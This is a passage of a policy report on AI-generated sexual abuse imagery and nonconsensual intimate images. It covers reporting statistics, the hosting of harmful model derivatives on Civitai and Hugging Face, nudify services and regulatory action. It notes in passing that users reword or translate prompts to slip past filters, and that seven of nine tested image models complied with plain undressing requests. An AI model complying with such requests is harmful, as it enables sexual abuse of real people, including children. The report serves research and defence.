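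In another version of the page, NCMEC gives a much larger 2025 total of 1.5 million reports, but adds that Amazon's AI services submitted 1.1 million of them with no information that anyone could act on. Amazon's reports nearly quadruple the national total. Without them, it is roughly 400,000, the figure that EconoTimes' *U.S. CyberTipline Logged More Than 400,000 AI-Linked Reports in 2025* (2026) repeated in November.

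NCMEC divides the 400,000 as follows:

| What the report concerned | Reports in 2025 |
|---|---|
| CSAM that a company found in AI training data | 12,000+ |
| A user generating or possessing AI-generated CSAM | 7,000+ |
| A user trying to generate it by uploading a file and entering a text prompt | 30,000+ |
| A user engaging with or altering a CSAM file through AI, with no text prompt | 145,000+ |
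| Other exploitation involving AI, such as through chat | 3,000+ |
| A link to AI, but too little information to tell how anyone used it | 200,000+ |

Fewer than 2% of the reports fall in the second row, the only one that clearly concerns finished AI-generated CSAM in a user's hands. Half don't explain what the AI did. The number of reports also isn't the number of images or victims, since one report can contain many files and several reports can concern the same child.

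NCMEC's count of files is closer to a count of images. Its staff labelled more than 158,000 pictures and videos as AI-generated between January 2023 and December 2025. The reporting companies had labelled just over 11,000, although the form had had a box for this since October 2023. NCMEC also knows of more than 275 children whom offenders directly victimised with AI-generated CSAM in 2024 and 2025, and in many cases the offender was someone in the child's life.

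### Images and videos found online

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds CSAM online and works to have it removed, announced in October 2026 that its analysts had identified more AI-generated abuse images in the first half of the year than in all of 2025. Pandey (2026), in *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%*, gives the numbers as 6,310 and 4,512 respectively. The 40% rise compares six months with twelve, so the monthly rate was about 2.8 times as high. Girls appeared in 98% of the images for which analysts had recorded age and gender.

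The figures for video have risen far more sharply. The IWF found 13 photorealistic AI videos of child sexual abuse in 2024 and 3,440 in 2025, an increase of 26,362% according to the IWF announcement quoted by Kamachee and colleagues. The percentage is so high because the 2024 count was so low, but 3,440 videos in a year is alarming in itself, and many show real, recognisable children.

The IWF's image count is far smaller than NCMEC's because IWF analysts record what they find and assess, while NCMEC receives files from companies with vast numbers of users. Adding the two counts together would be meaningless, and neither is an estimate of all the AI-generated CSAM in existence.

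### What the counts leave out

Downloads are a poor measure of how many images people make, since a downloaded model may never be opened or may be used to make thousands of pictures. Platforms also seem to count downloads differently. In Wang and colleagues' data, the average model had about 1,500 downloads on Civitai and 23,000 on an archive made up entirely of copies from other sites.

Many derivatives never appear in public. Users trained 446,000 adapters on Civitai in 2024, but Wagner and Cetinic found only 221,304 listed there in January 2025, regardless of when they were made. Even if every listed adapter had been trained on Civitai in 2024, more than half of those trained that year would be missing from the listings. Many of the missing adapters were probably failed attempts or private experiments. Nobody outside the company can tell how many depicted a colleague or a neighbour, and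 adapters trained on home computers leave no record.

These sources contain no figures for adults equivalent to NCMEC's, so the scale of NCII has to be estimated from surveys and the supply of models. Hawkins and colleagues cite one survey in which 15% of American high-school students had heard of a sexual deepfake of someone associated with their school. Another found that 13% of British teenagers had some experience of a sexual deepfake. Neither result shows what software was used to make the deepfakes.

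The CyberTipline figures can't show how much child abuse comes from open-weight models, because reports come disproportionately from services where the company can see what users do. Someone who uploads a child's photograph to a hosted service may trigger a report immediately, while a picture made at home triggers none until it reaches a site that detects it or a person who reports it. A rise in reports may also partly reflect better detection at hosted services, as well as more abuse.

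Not all the growth in abusive images can be attributed to downloadable models, although the growth in derivatives shows that many people want them. An image rarely comes with reliable evidence of which model made it, and closed models contribute too. Kamachee and colleagues cite an analysis that found xAI's Grok produced 7,751 sexualised images in one hour in January 2026.

### Few platforms and few base models

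The most useful pattern for designing a defence is that a few organisations host most of the harmful derivatives. In the hand-labelled sample, Civitai hosted about 1,900 of the models of real people and Hugging Face about 200. Wang and colleagues found 79% of the models in their study on two of the eight platforms, Civitai and the archive.

Base models are similarly concentrated. Of the 22,135 models in Wang and colleagues' collection with a known base, 79% come from three families. One is Stable Diffusion 1.x and 2.x, and other developers built the other two on SDXL, so all three trace back to Stability AI's releases of 2022 and 2023. A developer's decisions before publishing a popular base model can shape what people make for years.

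Uploads are also concentrated, though less obviously. In Hawkins and colleagues' main count, 2,804 people had uploaded the 34,439 models, and one of them had uploaded 975. Half had uploaded only one model each, while the other half, about 1,400 people, had uploaded 96% of the total. Suspending repeat offenders could therefore slow the supply considerably, provided they don't return under new names. Cutting off tips would achieve less, because all the tips for these models came to only about $1,500.

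Downloads, by contrast, are spread across many victims. The 100 most popular models of real people had 1.4 million downloads, just under a tenth of the total. Removing only those would leave most of the demand untouched and do nothing for the thousands of less famous people whose models each had a few hundred downloads. A rule against all models of real people would cover them without each person having to discover the model and complain.

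Some of this concentration comes from where researchers looked. Hawkins and colleagues chose Civitai partly because its tags made counting possible, and Kamachee and colleagues dropped most of the sites they visited because those sites offered no counts. Private groups may hold a large share of the uncounted models.

Hawkins and colleagues found no models on Civitai designed for photorealistic pictures of minors, and they note that people usually share child sexual abuse material (CSAM) in more restricted settings. The 1,105 models that Wang and colleagues found show that the problem also exists on public platforms, though that category doesn't separate drawings from realistic pictures. Pressure on a few large platforms can reach much of the known supply of models depicting adult women, but it is likely to reach a smaller share of the models used to abuse children.

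## Can model-hosting platforms keep harmful derivatives out of circulation?

Platforms can make harmful derivatives much harder to find, but they can't recall copies people have already downloaded. The clearest test began in May 2025, when Civitai banned all models of real people. It deleted at least 50,000 of them, and by July users had reuploaded more than 5,000 to Hugging Face.

### What a platform can learn from an upload

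A model file is a long list of numbers, and a moderator can't tell from them what pictures the model will make. Platforms therefore judge a model mostly by what comes with the file.

| Evidence | What it can reveal | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Name, tags and description | The person or theme that the uploader advertises | The uploader writes them and may leave out the real purpose |
| Sample images | What the uploader wants visitors to see | Modest samples don't rule out sexual use |
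| Stated base model | Which licence applies, and sometimes whether an adapter is for use with a pornographic model | The base model may have many lawful uses |
| Uploader's account | Earlier violations and mass uploads | A banned user may return under a new name |
| Pictures from a test run | What the model does in practice | Someone must choose the prompts and judge the results |

A platform can also recognise an exact copy of a file that it has already removed.

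Running the model is the strongest check and the most expensive, but the computing itself is affordable. At nine seconds per picture, roughly the speed of a home graphics card, making 20 test pictures with an adapter would take three minutes. Testing all 446,000 adapters that users trained on Civitai in 2024 would take about 22,300 hours, which three cards could handle in a year.

It is harder to judge an adapter by the pictures it generates. Many adapters respond fully only to a particular trigger word, so a test without that word may miss what they can do. A reviewer can't tell from a realistic picture of an unfamiliar woman whether she is a real person. Han and colleagues found that automatic detectors also raise many false alarms. Testing whether an adapter can produce CSAM is also legally risky, because the test itself could produce illegal images.

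Rules based on a derivative's stated base model are easy to apply but can miss most abusive derivatives. In July 2025, Civitai stopped allowing new sexual images made with certain Stability AI models, following restrictions that Stability AI had imposed. Those models stayed available for download, and the change didn't affect Stable Diffusion 1.5, SDXL or models derived from SDXL. Most of the abusive derivatives that Wang and colleagues traced to a base model came from these unaffected model families.

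### Why a general adult model is harder to judge

The main question about an adapter named after an actress is whether she agreed to it. A platform can reasonably assume she didn't unless the uploader shows otherwise. Hawkins and colleagues found no mention of the subject's consent in any of the Hugging Face model descriptions they examined.

A general adult model isn't specific to any one person, and adults can use it lawfully for fiction or for pictures of people who have consented. Kamachee and colleagues point out that making consensual sexual images requires the same or very similar abilities as making NCII, so testing a model's output can't separate the two uses.

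The harm often comes from combining a face adapter with a base model made for sexual content, and each file can pass a check on its own. Sometimes the uploader reveals the intended use. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* reported that most of the adapters it discussed had file names or descriptions pairing them with pornographic image generators.

A platform that wants to prevent users from combining adult models with models of real people can ban either kind. Banning adult models affects many lawful users, while banning models of real people affects satire and fan art. Civitai eventually banned models of real people and kept adult ones.

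### Bans, reports, gates and search limits

When a platform bans a whole category of models, moderators don't have to prove that someone used a particular model for abuse, and victims don't have to report each model, perhaps on several sites.

Gated downloads require users to sign in, accept terms, pay or wait for approval. They discourage casual users and can leave a record of who obtained a file. According to Releasebot's *Civitai Release Notes* (2026), Civitai lets creators give people free access to restricted models through links, see who claimed each link and withdraw a person's access. Withdrawing access doesn't delete files already saved.

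Platforms can also leave a model online but keep it out of search results. Kamachee and colleagues compare this with online piracy, citing a finding that legal sales rose by 11 to 14% when search engines removed links to pirated material. The comparison supports the idea that inconvenience changes behaviour, but it isn't exact, because people who can't find a pirated film can buy it. People looking for NCII have no lawful substitute, so they must either give up or keep looking.

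### How Civitai came to ban models of real people

Before 2025, Civitai prohibited sexual or suggestive pictures of real people but allowed models of them. Hawkins and colleagues identified this as a loophole. An uploader could offer a model that many people would use for sexual images, as long as the pictures advertising it were modest. Civitai let people ask for the removal of their own likeness, but this helped only those who knew about the model. The news site 404 Media reported that Civitai had also blocked prompts combining celebrities' names with sexual terms on its own image generator, but this did not affect models that people downloaded and ran at home.

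Under pressure from payment companies, Civitai made larger changes in the spring of 2025. It banned several kinds of extreme sexual content, stopped creators earning money from content showing real people and made that content harder to find, according to 404 Media. Civitai still lost its card processor. 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off* reported that from 23 May users would be unable to buy memberships or Buzz, the site's virtual currency, by card.

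On 22 May, Civitai's *Policy Update* (2025) banned all models and images based on real people, whether famous or private, even if the picture was innocent. The ban included film characters with a recognisable actor's face, such as Harrison Ford's Indiana Jones. Uploaders could still retrieve their files for a short time.

Civitai wrote that specialist payment companies required the change before they would continue talks, and that it had to finish the work within the week. That deadline makes money the most likely immediate cause, though Civitai also mentioned the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which had become law that week, and the European Union's AI Act. Hawkins and colleagues had counted celebrity models dating from the site's first month, so the problem was two and a half years old by then.

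Another platform, Tensor.Art, soon took a similar step and "temporarily" restricted pornographic and celebrity models, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms*. Some restrictions were evidently still in place in May 2026, when Kamachee and colleagues left Tensor.Art out of a search on the grounds that it actively moderated such material.

### The copies on Hugging Face

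Civitai users had begun organising an archive earlier in May, when the first policy changes appeared, and worked faster once the ban was public. In July, 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* described the resulting effort, in which a chat group with hundreds of members was finding deleted models and uploading them to Hugging Face, using software that handled them in batches.

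The copies had generic names, so a search for a celebrity on Hugging Face would not find them. The archivists ran a separate website that matched each deleted model to its copies. 404 Media found more than 5,000 of the copies by checking that website against a list of deleted models from Wagner and Cetinic, who had earlier surveyed Civitai's adapters. The researchers' data showed that Civitai had deleted at least 50,000 models of real people.

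Readers have disagreed about whether Hugging Face's rules allowed these models. Hawkins and colleagues quoted a ban on content published without "the explicit consent of the people represented", which would cover almost all of the models. 404 Media found nothing in the policy that explicitly prohibited models of real people, only bans on deceptive content and on sexual content made without consent. Under this narrower reading, a plain face adapter with a generic name breaks no obvious rule until someone uses it to make such content.

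Some models clearly did break the rules. A week after 404 Media's report, Transformer found dozens that were explicitly for making pornographic images of female celebrities. One was for making sexual content with a teenage-looking likeness of an actress, and it had been on Hugging Face for almost five months. Kamachee and colleagues say some models stayed up for nearly five months despite multiple requests, but Transformer's account supports only the length of time online, not that Hugging Face had known about the model for that long. The model must also have been uploaded before Civitai's ban, so the ban can't have caused the upload.

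Transformer sent Hugging Face links to everything it had reviewed. The company removed some of the models but left others, including a video model whose description referred to a film released when the same actress was 15. It also left the most prolific uploaders' accounts open. A spokesperson said staff were always working to identify content that broke the guidelines, and asked people to report it.

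About a year later, Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official* found that the teenage-looking model was gone and that the earlier uploaders had lost some or all of their content, though most still seemed to have their accounts. Another user was hosting more than a dozen tools, none with an age check, for making fake nudes of people in and around politics, including sitting members of Congress.

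Hugging Face hosts over 2 million models, according to *Hugging Face* by eSafety, the Australian online-safety regulator, and most are for unrelated tasks such as translation. But many of the files that Transformer found had explicit names, so the platform could have found them too with a simple text search.

### What changed by the end of 2026

Civitai rebuilt its moderation in 2025. Its own account, *From Regex to Real-Time* (2025), describes an old system that matched text against 18,000 concepts and often needed days of engineering work to cover a new problem. The new system uses AI to compare images with written policies, which staff can revise and test within hours. It also scans model descriptions, looks for celebrities and other known people, and uses tools from the child-protection charity Thorn to detect CSAM. Users contribute millions of image ratings each month.

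Civitai gives no error rates for the checks it lists. Nearly all of them examine text or images, and none involves running an uploaded model to see what it produces. Detection of known people is likely to work much better for an actress than for a private woman whose face is in no database.

The changes did win back a payment company. In October 2025, Civitai opened an all-ages site that accepts cards, and by autumn 2026 it was running that alongside a separate site for mature content. The release notes collected by Releasebot show several further changes in October and November 2026:

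- Civitai began to refuse model files that are already live under another creator's name. This mainly protects creators from copying, but the same technique could keep out banned files.
- An appeals form now lets owners challenge the removal of a model.
- The all-ages site's terms now explicitly prohibit sexual content involving minors "in any style", which includes drawings.
- Civitai stopped checking the captions that users write for their training pictures and now checks only the trigger word.
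- A creator can give one model different titles, descriptions and covers on the two sites, although both offer the same files.

Captions can reveal what a trainer wants the model to learn, so dropping the caption check removes a possible warning. The trigger word may not reveal this, since it can be a meaningless string.

There is less public evidence of change at Hugging Face. The reports from 2025 and 2026 show it removing particular models after journalists pointed them out, but don't show it searching systematically for similar ones. *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* (Stan, 2026) covers a European watchdog's finding that seven of nine leading image tools on the platform would undress a woman in response to a plain prompt.

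In May 2026, a year after the ban, Kamachee and colleagues searched both platforms for terms commonly associated with NCII and CSAM. They found over 29,000 models, particularly on Civitai, where they counted only models for adult content, which the site still allows. They caution that having one of these terms in its name isn't a clear sign that a model specialises in abuse, and several of the terms are ordinary words. The result suggests that many models deserve a closer look, but it doesn't show that 29,000 abusive models were online or that the ban on real people had failed.

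### Paying someone to make a model

Removing existing models doesn't stop people from requesting new ones. In 2023, Civitai introduced "bounties", which are public requests for a custom model or image. The requester offers payment in Buzz, a virtual currency sold at 1,000 to the dollar. 404 Media's *Giant AI Platform Introduces ‘Bounties’ for Deepfakes of Real People* found at least one request for a model of a private person with no significant presence online.

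In *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes*, Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer examined 4,847 of these requests, made between October 2023 and January 2025. About 62% asked for a LoRA adapter, which the buyer could reuse indefinitely and share. The average payment was about $6 for requests that allowed adult content and $5.30 for the others. The true averages may be higher because some buyers also paid makers privately, but custom derivatives were evidently cheap.

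The researchers confirmed 323 requests for depictions of real people, 289 for women and 31 for men. They classed only 24 as sexual, based on the sample images and the text. That count probably understates sexual use, because a buyer could combine an innocent-looking face adapter with an adult model.

Civitai's main safeguard was a notice on the page that permitted only work-safe, non-commercial images of the person and gave that person a way to request removal. The notice appeared on 86% of the non-sexual requests involving real people but on only 14 of the 24 sexual ones (58%), where it mattered most. Its non-commercial condition was also odd on pages that offered payment for the work.

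In August 2024, Civitai banned requests involving real people altogether, but Ghosh and colleagues found that the requests continued. Their data end before the May 2025 ban, so it's unclear from their study whether enforcement later improved. The requests also show how hard it is to check consent. Three requesters claimed they wanted pictures of themselves. Another claimed the woman in his sample photographs was his wife after other users objected, and Civitai had no way to confirm this with her.

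In November 2026, Civitai added a service that lets users hire creators directly for work such as custom adapters. The site holds the buyer's payment, made in Buzz, until the buyer accepts the work. The launch note mentions moderation but doesn't explain how it works. Direct hiring could leave fewer public requests for outsiders to study.

### Voluntary commitments on child safety

Civitai has also joined Safety by Design, a voluntary programme run by Thorn and the non-profit All Tech Is Human. Participating companies commit to principles for preventing the creation and spread of AI-generated CSAM, from model training through to distribution.

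Hawkins and colleagues cite a progress report in which Civitai said it had blocked 400 attempts to upload models optimised for CSAM and was removing about five to ten models a month. They take this, together with the lack of photorealistic models of minors in their own search, as a sign that active enforcement works. The contrast with the site's celebrity models, which Civitai's rules then allowed, is striking.

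The figures include only what Civitai caught, and the monthly removals show that some models passed the first check. The programme also doesn't cover sites that choose not to join.

### Did the ban reduce harm or move it?

Nobody appears to have published a count of downloads before and after Civitai's ban, so its effect on use remains uncertain. The best available comparison, of the 50,000 deletions with the 5,000 copies, suggests that about one model in ten had reappeared on Hugging Face by July 2025. The true share that survived is higher, because 404 Media counted only what it could find on one platform while users were still uploading, and other archives also hold copies.

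A copy on Hugging Face can still reach many people. In late 2024, before the ban, the 197 models of real people that Hawkins and colleagues found there were downloaded about 78,000 times in a month, or roughly 400 times each. That sample left out rarely downloaded models, and the models in it had descriptive names. The archived copies are harder to come across by chance, but anyone who knows about the archivists' website can find them easily.

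The ban probably most hinders people who didn't already have a model. An archive preserves old models, but it doesn't replace the steady supply of new ones that Civitai had been gaining. Civitai also gave model makers a large audience, rankings and tips, which they don't get by posting a file anonymously on another site. Someone who wants a model of a classmate can still train one at home, but has to learn how or find someone who will do it.

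The ban did much less for a celebrity whose model people had already downloaded thousands of times. She could still benefit if platforms quickly removed copies and closed repeat uploaders' accounts. Transformer found that a few users had uploaded much of the celebrity material on Hugging Face, so this would not require millions of separate decisions.

### What the platforms and developers give up

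Civitai's ban on models of real people removed harmless fan art along with tools for abuse, and it made no exception for people who wanted a model of themselves. Civitai told its users that the decision was difficult and that it saw value in such models. It said it was working with other companies on ways to verify consent, which might allow some of them to return. Hawkins and colleagues suggest that platforms require evidence of consent before hosting a model of a person.

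Political satire is a harder case. The copies on Hugging Face included two models of Vladimir Putin, and 404 Media noted that people might use them to mock him. Earlier, 404 Media reported in *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping* that the company had removed models of the Chinese president singing while similar ones of Joe Biden stayed up. A platform that decides such cases one at a time can end up protecting some powerful people more than others.

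Open-source developers worry about the broader effects of platform restrictions because they use the same platforms to share models for research, art and small businesses. Kamachee and colleagues argue that platforms can reduce abuse without prohibiting capable open models. They also warn that some safety measures burden academics and small developers more than large companies. Testing every upload or requiring every uploader to prove their identity would burden these smaller groups much more than removing models openly intended for making sexual images of named women, which would barely affect them.

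Payment companies can force a platform to act within days, but they follow their own business interests and can put just as much pressure on platforms over lawful adult content. They have little leverage over a free archive that takes no card payments.

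## What can be stopped at services that run the models?

An operator who runs an open-weight model for other people can refuse abusive requests, even if someone could carry them out with the same model on a home computer. Many operators don't. AI Forensics, a European non-profit, examined popular demos on Hugging Face in mid-2026 and found almost none with code to check what users asked for or received. Operators of services built specifically to undress people in photographs don't want to refuse such requests.

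### What an operator can check

When someone asks a hosted service to edit a photograph, the operator's software can check the prompt and the photograph before the model runs, and the edited image before the user sees it. If any of these fails a check, the user gets an error message instead of an image. The operator can also log the attempt, suspend the account and report suspected CSAM to the authorities.

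A prompt filter saves computing by stopping a request before the model runs, but users can get around it by rewording the request or writing it in another language. A check on the uploaded photograph usually finds nothing wrong, since the person in it is clothed. A check on the finished picture works however the request is worded, but the operator has already paid to generate the picture by then.

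A hosted editor receives a photograph of a particular person, so its software can test whether a sexual output shows the same face. A model-hosting platform has no such photograph when it judges a general adult model. The test separates edits of the person shown from pictures of invented people, but it doesn't establish consent, because some users may be editing pictures of themselves.

A private user running the same weights can delete any of these checks, but visitors to a hosted service can't, so a refusal there has some effect. According to Stan, Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT refuse plain requests to undress someone in a photograph.

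### Few demos on Hugging Face check anything

Hugging Face hosts browser demos called Spaces, which visitors can use for free without installing anything. *Unmoderated by Design*, the AI Forensics study (Bouchaud and Semenzin, 2026), put the number of Spaces at 1.5 million in July 2026. A Space's creator writes its code and chooses the model, while Hugging Face provides the website and can also provide the computing, so either could add a safeguard.

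Hugging Face's rules prohibit sexual content made without consent, but Bouchaud and Semenzin found Spaces made specifically to undress people, running on the company's own computers. They also found user posts comparing undressing services by price and by how well each preserved the victim's face.

To see how common safeguards were, researchers collected the most-liked Spaces in 14 categories of generative task on 25 June 2026, taking up to 100 from each. They then used a language model to search for moderation in the source code of the nearly 500 Spaces that produced images or video. Only 3%, about 15 Spaces, showed any sign of checking the output, and none checked the prompt or the uploaded image.

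The few that did check usually relied on the filter that came with Stable Diffusion, which visitors to a Space can't switch off.

The code review could have missed some protections, either because the language model misread some of the code or because a Space sends its requests to another company's servers, which may run their own checks. The most-liked Spaces are not a random sample, but they are a sensible place to look because so many people use them.

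A missing filter would matter less if the model itself couldn't make sexual images. Bouchaud and Semenzin therefore identified the models behind the top-ranked image-editing Spaces and gave each one the same plain request to undress a person in a photograph. The photograph was AI-generated, so no real person was involved, and they didn't try to get around refusals. Seven of the nine models complied.

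One request to each of nine models can't show how often a model would refuse other requests, and the two that didn't comply might have done so with different wording. But the test used the leading image editors on the site and the sort of request an unskilled person would make. Han and colleagues found that many derivatives kept a fair degree of safety, but they tested a much broader group of models in a different way. Their more reassuring results don't reduce the risk to people whose photographs are put into one of the seven models that complied.

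### What people asked a test demo to do

No public collection of real requests to these demos existed, so Bouchaud and Semenzin built their own image-editing Spaces. These looked like ordinary editing tools, with no hint of sexual use. For a week, the Spaces recorded what people submitted, returned an error message every time, and generated no images.

After removing duplicates, the researchers had 1,081 submissions in 33 languages. They classified these with Gemma 4, an open-weight model from Google, and checked a subset by hand. The right-hand column below gives approximate numbers of requests, calculated from their percentages.

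| Type of request | Reported share | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 73% of all requests | 789 |
| Seeking to undress or otherwise sexualise the person shown | 83% of sexual requests | 655 |
| Targeting a minor | 6.7% of sexual requests | 53 |
| Involving a recognisable person | 3.6% of all requests | 39 |

About 61% of the requests were to sexualise the person in the photograph, and 95% of those people were women. The other requests included ordinary jobs such as removing a background or restoring an old picture.

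*Automated Detection of NCII Capability* (Bouchaud and Faddoul, 2026), a later note by the same organisation, puts the figure for children at up to 4.5% of cases, slightly below the 4.9% of all requests implied by the percentages in the original study. Either figure means about 50 requests in one week, on demos that nobody had advertised for the purpose.

The study found that recognisable people made up only a small share of Civitai's derivatives, and most of them were public figures. An image editor doesn't need an adapter trained on its subject, because it takes the person's appearance from a single photograph. A platform could therefore delete every model of a real person without preventing abuse carried out with image editors.

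Bouchaud and Semenzin call 73% a lower bound on the share of explicit requests that such demos receive, since theirs weren't marketed for sexual use. That is plausible for demos that openly advertise undressing, but not necessarily for image-editing demos in general. People whose requests mainstream services refuse have a reason to try an unfamiliar demo, whereas someone who wants to remove a background can use almost any of those services. Because visitors chose to use the demos, 73% isn't a reliable estimate for Hugging Face's users as a whole.

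It is also unclear how many people made the requests, because the researchers protected privacy by not recording accounts or internet addresses. A visitor who received an error might have reworded the request several times, and removing duplicates wouldn't necessarily catch the reworded versions. The study gives no error rate for the automatic classification. This matters most for requests involving minors, because that group is small and a few mistakes would change the figure noticeably.

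The researchers also could not tell how many of the photographs showed real people. Some may have been AI-generated, and a few users may have submitted pictures of themselves. The number of potential victims is therefore uncertain, but hundreds of attempts to sexualise the person in a photograph are still strong evidence of demand.

### Could Hugging Face screen the demos?

Senator Margaret Hassan wrote to Hugging Face's chief executive on 30 July 2026 (US Congress Joint Economic Committee, 2026). Citing WIRED, she said the company had acknowledged a "gap" in the use of safeguards among some developers of image-editing tools and was working on it. It had also reportedly said that filtering prompts or scanning outputs across the whole platform wasn't technically possible. Hassan asked what the company had tried and how many tools it had removed, and set a deadline of 20 August.

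The technical objection has some substance. Spaces run code that their creators write, and creators can handle prompts and images in different ways, so Hugging Face can't insert one filter at the same point in every program. But it could test the programs from the outside, as a visitor would, and act against those that produce NCII.

Bouchaud and Faddoul built a prototype of such a test in August. It checks two things about a demo's output: whether the picture is sexual, and whether it still shows the person in the original photograph. Existing open-source programs can do both. For the second check, a face-recognition program converts each face into a list of numbers, arranged so that pictures of the same person produce similar lists. If a is the list for the original face and b the list for the output, a common measure of similarity is:

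s = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

A score near 1 means the faces are very alike, and a score near 0 means they have little in common. The tester chooses a threshold above which two faces count as the same person. A high threshold misses faces that the editor has slightly changed, while a low one flags pictures of strangers. Bouchaud and Faddoul acknowledge that any threshold is arbitrary.

A sexual-content check that looks for nudity could also easily miss some requested images, because some visitors to the test demos asked for degrading sexual images in which the woman stayed dressed. The face comparison fails when a user names a celebrity without uploading a photograph. Another program could recognise celebrities, though few requests in the July study involved them.

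A testing system has to operate the demos automatically. Bouchaud and Faddoul found that 83% (about 46) of the 55 image-editing Spaces that Hugging Face listed as trending used Gradio, a toolkit for building AI demos that lets other programs send requests to them. Their prototype found several Spaces that could undress an arbitrary person. This shows that testing is feasible, but their note doesn't give an error rate or a total, so we can't tell from it how accurate testing would be on a large scale.

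Hugging Face would have to repeat the tests, because a creator can change a Space at any time. It would also need an appeals process for creators whose demos it wrongly flagged. Even so, testing a few dozen popular editors is a modest task for a company of its size, and it would not affect unrelated demos.

When abuse is rare, a filter on individual requests wrongly blocks more requests for each abusive one it stops. Suppose a filter catches 90% of abusive requests and wrongly blocks 5% of the others. On the 1,081 requests in the AI Forensics test, it would stop about 590 attempts to sexualise someone and wrongly block about 21 other requests. On a service where only one request in 1,000 is abusive, the same filter would wrongly block about 55 requests for each abusive one it stopped. A large general service therefore needs a more accurate filter, or a second check before it refuses a request,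 while the operator of a heavily abused image editor has little excuse for not using a filter.

*Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA* (Loupia, 2026) reported that Sarah El Haïry, France's High Commissioner for Children, had referred the study's findings to the European Commission, to the French media regulator Arcom and to Pharos, the police service that receives reports of illegal online content. The Commission said it was examining them (Brandstätter, 2026, *Hugging Face on EU radar over alleged AI-generated sexual abuse content*).

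### Nudify services and the companies they depend on

A "nudify" service is a website, app or chat bot that makes a sexual image from a photograph of a clothed person. Some have operated for years, and a picture can cost just a few cents. Open weights make it easier to launch a service, since an operator can start with a capable model instead of training one.

Indicator's *AI nudifiers pivot to video* describes services that charge monthly subscriptions or sell virtual coins. More and more of them can turn one photograph into a short explicit video. They find customers through platforms run by Apple, Google, Meta, Telegram and X. Bouchaud and Semenzin add that abusers on Telegram have built bots that generate images inside the groups where members share them.

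Moderation rules don't work against an operator whose product is abuse, but other companies can still make the business harder to run by withdrawing what they supply.

| Supplier | What it provides | Likely effect if it withdraws |
|---|---|---|
| Web host or computing provider | Servers for the website and the model | The service goes offline until it finds another provider |
| Payment company | Card payments for subscriptions or coins | Some customers give up, and others use a less convenient method |
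| App store | A trusted place to find and install the app | New customers have to find a website instead |
| Advertising or social platform | A supply of new customers | Growth slows, but existing customers can stay |
| Sign-in provider | Quick access through an account the customer already has | Signing up takes longer and seems less trustworthy |

Cutting off a service's servers does the most immediate damage, though the operator can move a copy of the model elsewhere. Cutting off its payments weakens the operator's financial reason for running it. The other measures mainly reduce the number of casual customers, who may include teenagers acting on impulse after seeing an advertisement.

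Suppliers have less influence over a service that only undresses people in images than payment companies had over Civitai, which could delete its models of real people and keep the rest of its business. The undressing service would have no business left if it complied, so its operator has a strong reason to look for a less careful supplier. Several suppliers would have to act at about the same time to keep the service from recovering quickly.

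They would also need a rule narrow enough to spare lawful adult businesses. They could often base it on a service's own advertising, such as a promise to undress anyone in a photograph.

### A large provider leaves Australia

The Australian regulator eSafety has forced a UK-based company to withdraw from Australia. The company ran three of the world's most widely used nudify services, which Australians were visiting about 100,000 times a month. The services had featured in well-known cases involving sexual images of school students.

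In September 2025, eSafety formally warned the company that it was breaking Australia's mandatory industry codes and standards by allowing people to use its services to make child sexual exploitation material. According to eSafety, the company had no safeguards to prevent this and had even marketed options for sexualised images of schoolgirls. The company then blocked access from Australia. Companies that don't comply can face penalties of up to A$49.5 million.

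The case shows that a regulator can influence a foreign company without first proving who made a particular image. The regulator only had to show that the service lacked the required protections. The result came within months and affected three services at once, which is far quicker than having each victim pursue each user.

The withdrawal's effect on abuse is harder to judge. The figure of 100,000 monthly visits doesn't show how many people used the services or how many images they made, since one customer may visit many times and some visitors make nothing. The eSafety Commissioner, Julie Inman Grant, expected a "tangible impact" on the number of children victimised, but the announcement contains no later figures on use. Former customers may have stopped, found another service or got around the block. The company also withdrew only from Australia, so customers elsewhere could still use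 the same services, even to make images of Australian children.

Separately, the regulator got Hugging Face to change its terms after finding that Australians had downloaded models from the platform and used them to make abuse images, some showing real children. The terms now require account holders to reduce the risk that people will use their models to make child sexual exploitation or pro-terror material. If Hugging Face learns of a breach, it must enforce the terms or risk action by eSafety.

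The great majority of demos still had no visible checks when AI Forensics examined them the following summer. The new terms, as eSafety describes them, also don't cover sexual images of adults, who were the targets of most sexual requests in the AI Forensics test.

### Who gives up, and who moves on

This kind of abuse is easiest on hosted services. Bouchaud and Semenzin note that users typically generate images through online services instead of running a model themselves. Refusing requests, removing apps and blocking websites is therefore likely to stop some people who have a photograph and an impulse to misuse it but no technical skill. Their targets are mostly private individuals, whom bans on celebrity models do little to protect.

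More committed users can get help. University of Florida's *Tracing the online networks behind AI-generated nude images* describes a study of 282,154 posts on 4chan and 78,308 submissions on Reddit from June to November 2025. Technically skilled people gathered more on forums such as 4chan, while less skilled users were more active on sites such as Reddit. Some people, whom the researchers called "educators", answered questions, recommended resources and helped newcomers fix problems. Of these educators, 56.3% had helped less experienced users become more advanced.

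The networks adapted to enforcement by sharing tutorials and base models through private messaging apps. People who lose access to a hosted service may therefore be able to run a model at home, where no operator can stop them. The study doesn't show how many people do this after a closure. Learning to use a model still takes more time than uploading a photograph to a website, and a newcomer has to find someone willing to help. The researchers suggest acting against the people who teach others, whom they can identify from patterns in the posts, because each may enable many more users.

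The operator of a closed service can also start again, because the weights and the website's code are easy to copy to a new site with another name. A payment account in good standing, a place in an app store and an established audience are harder to replace. A closure is more likely to last if suppliers recognise the returning business and refuse it again. The European Union's ban on nudification tools, which Euronews' *L'UE interdit les outils de « nudification »* (2026) called a first step, gives suppliers another reason to refuse.

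## Can marks of origin identify images made with open weights?

Marks of origin can identify an image from an open-weight model if the person who made the image leaves them in place. Most people have little reason to remove a mark from an advertisement or a book cover, but someone who makes abusive images does, and on a home computer that person controls both the software and the weights. A mark is therefore useful evidence that a model made an image, but its absence tells an investigator almost nothing about the image's origin.

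Lawmakers are still making marks of origin compulsory. A European Union duty began to apply in August 2026, and a California law will impose a related duty on model-hosting platforms from January 2027.

### Four ways to recognise a generated image

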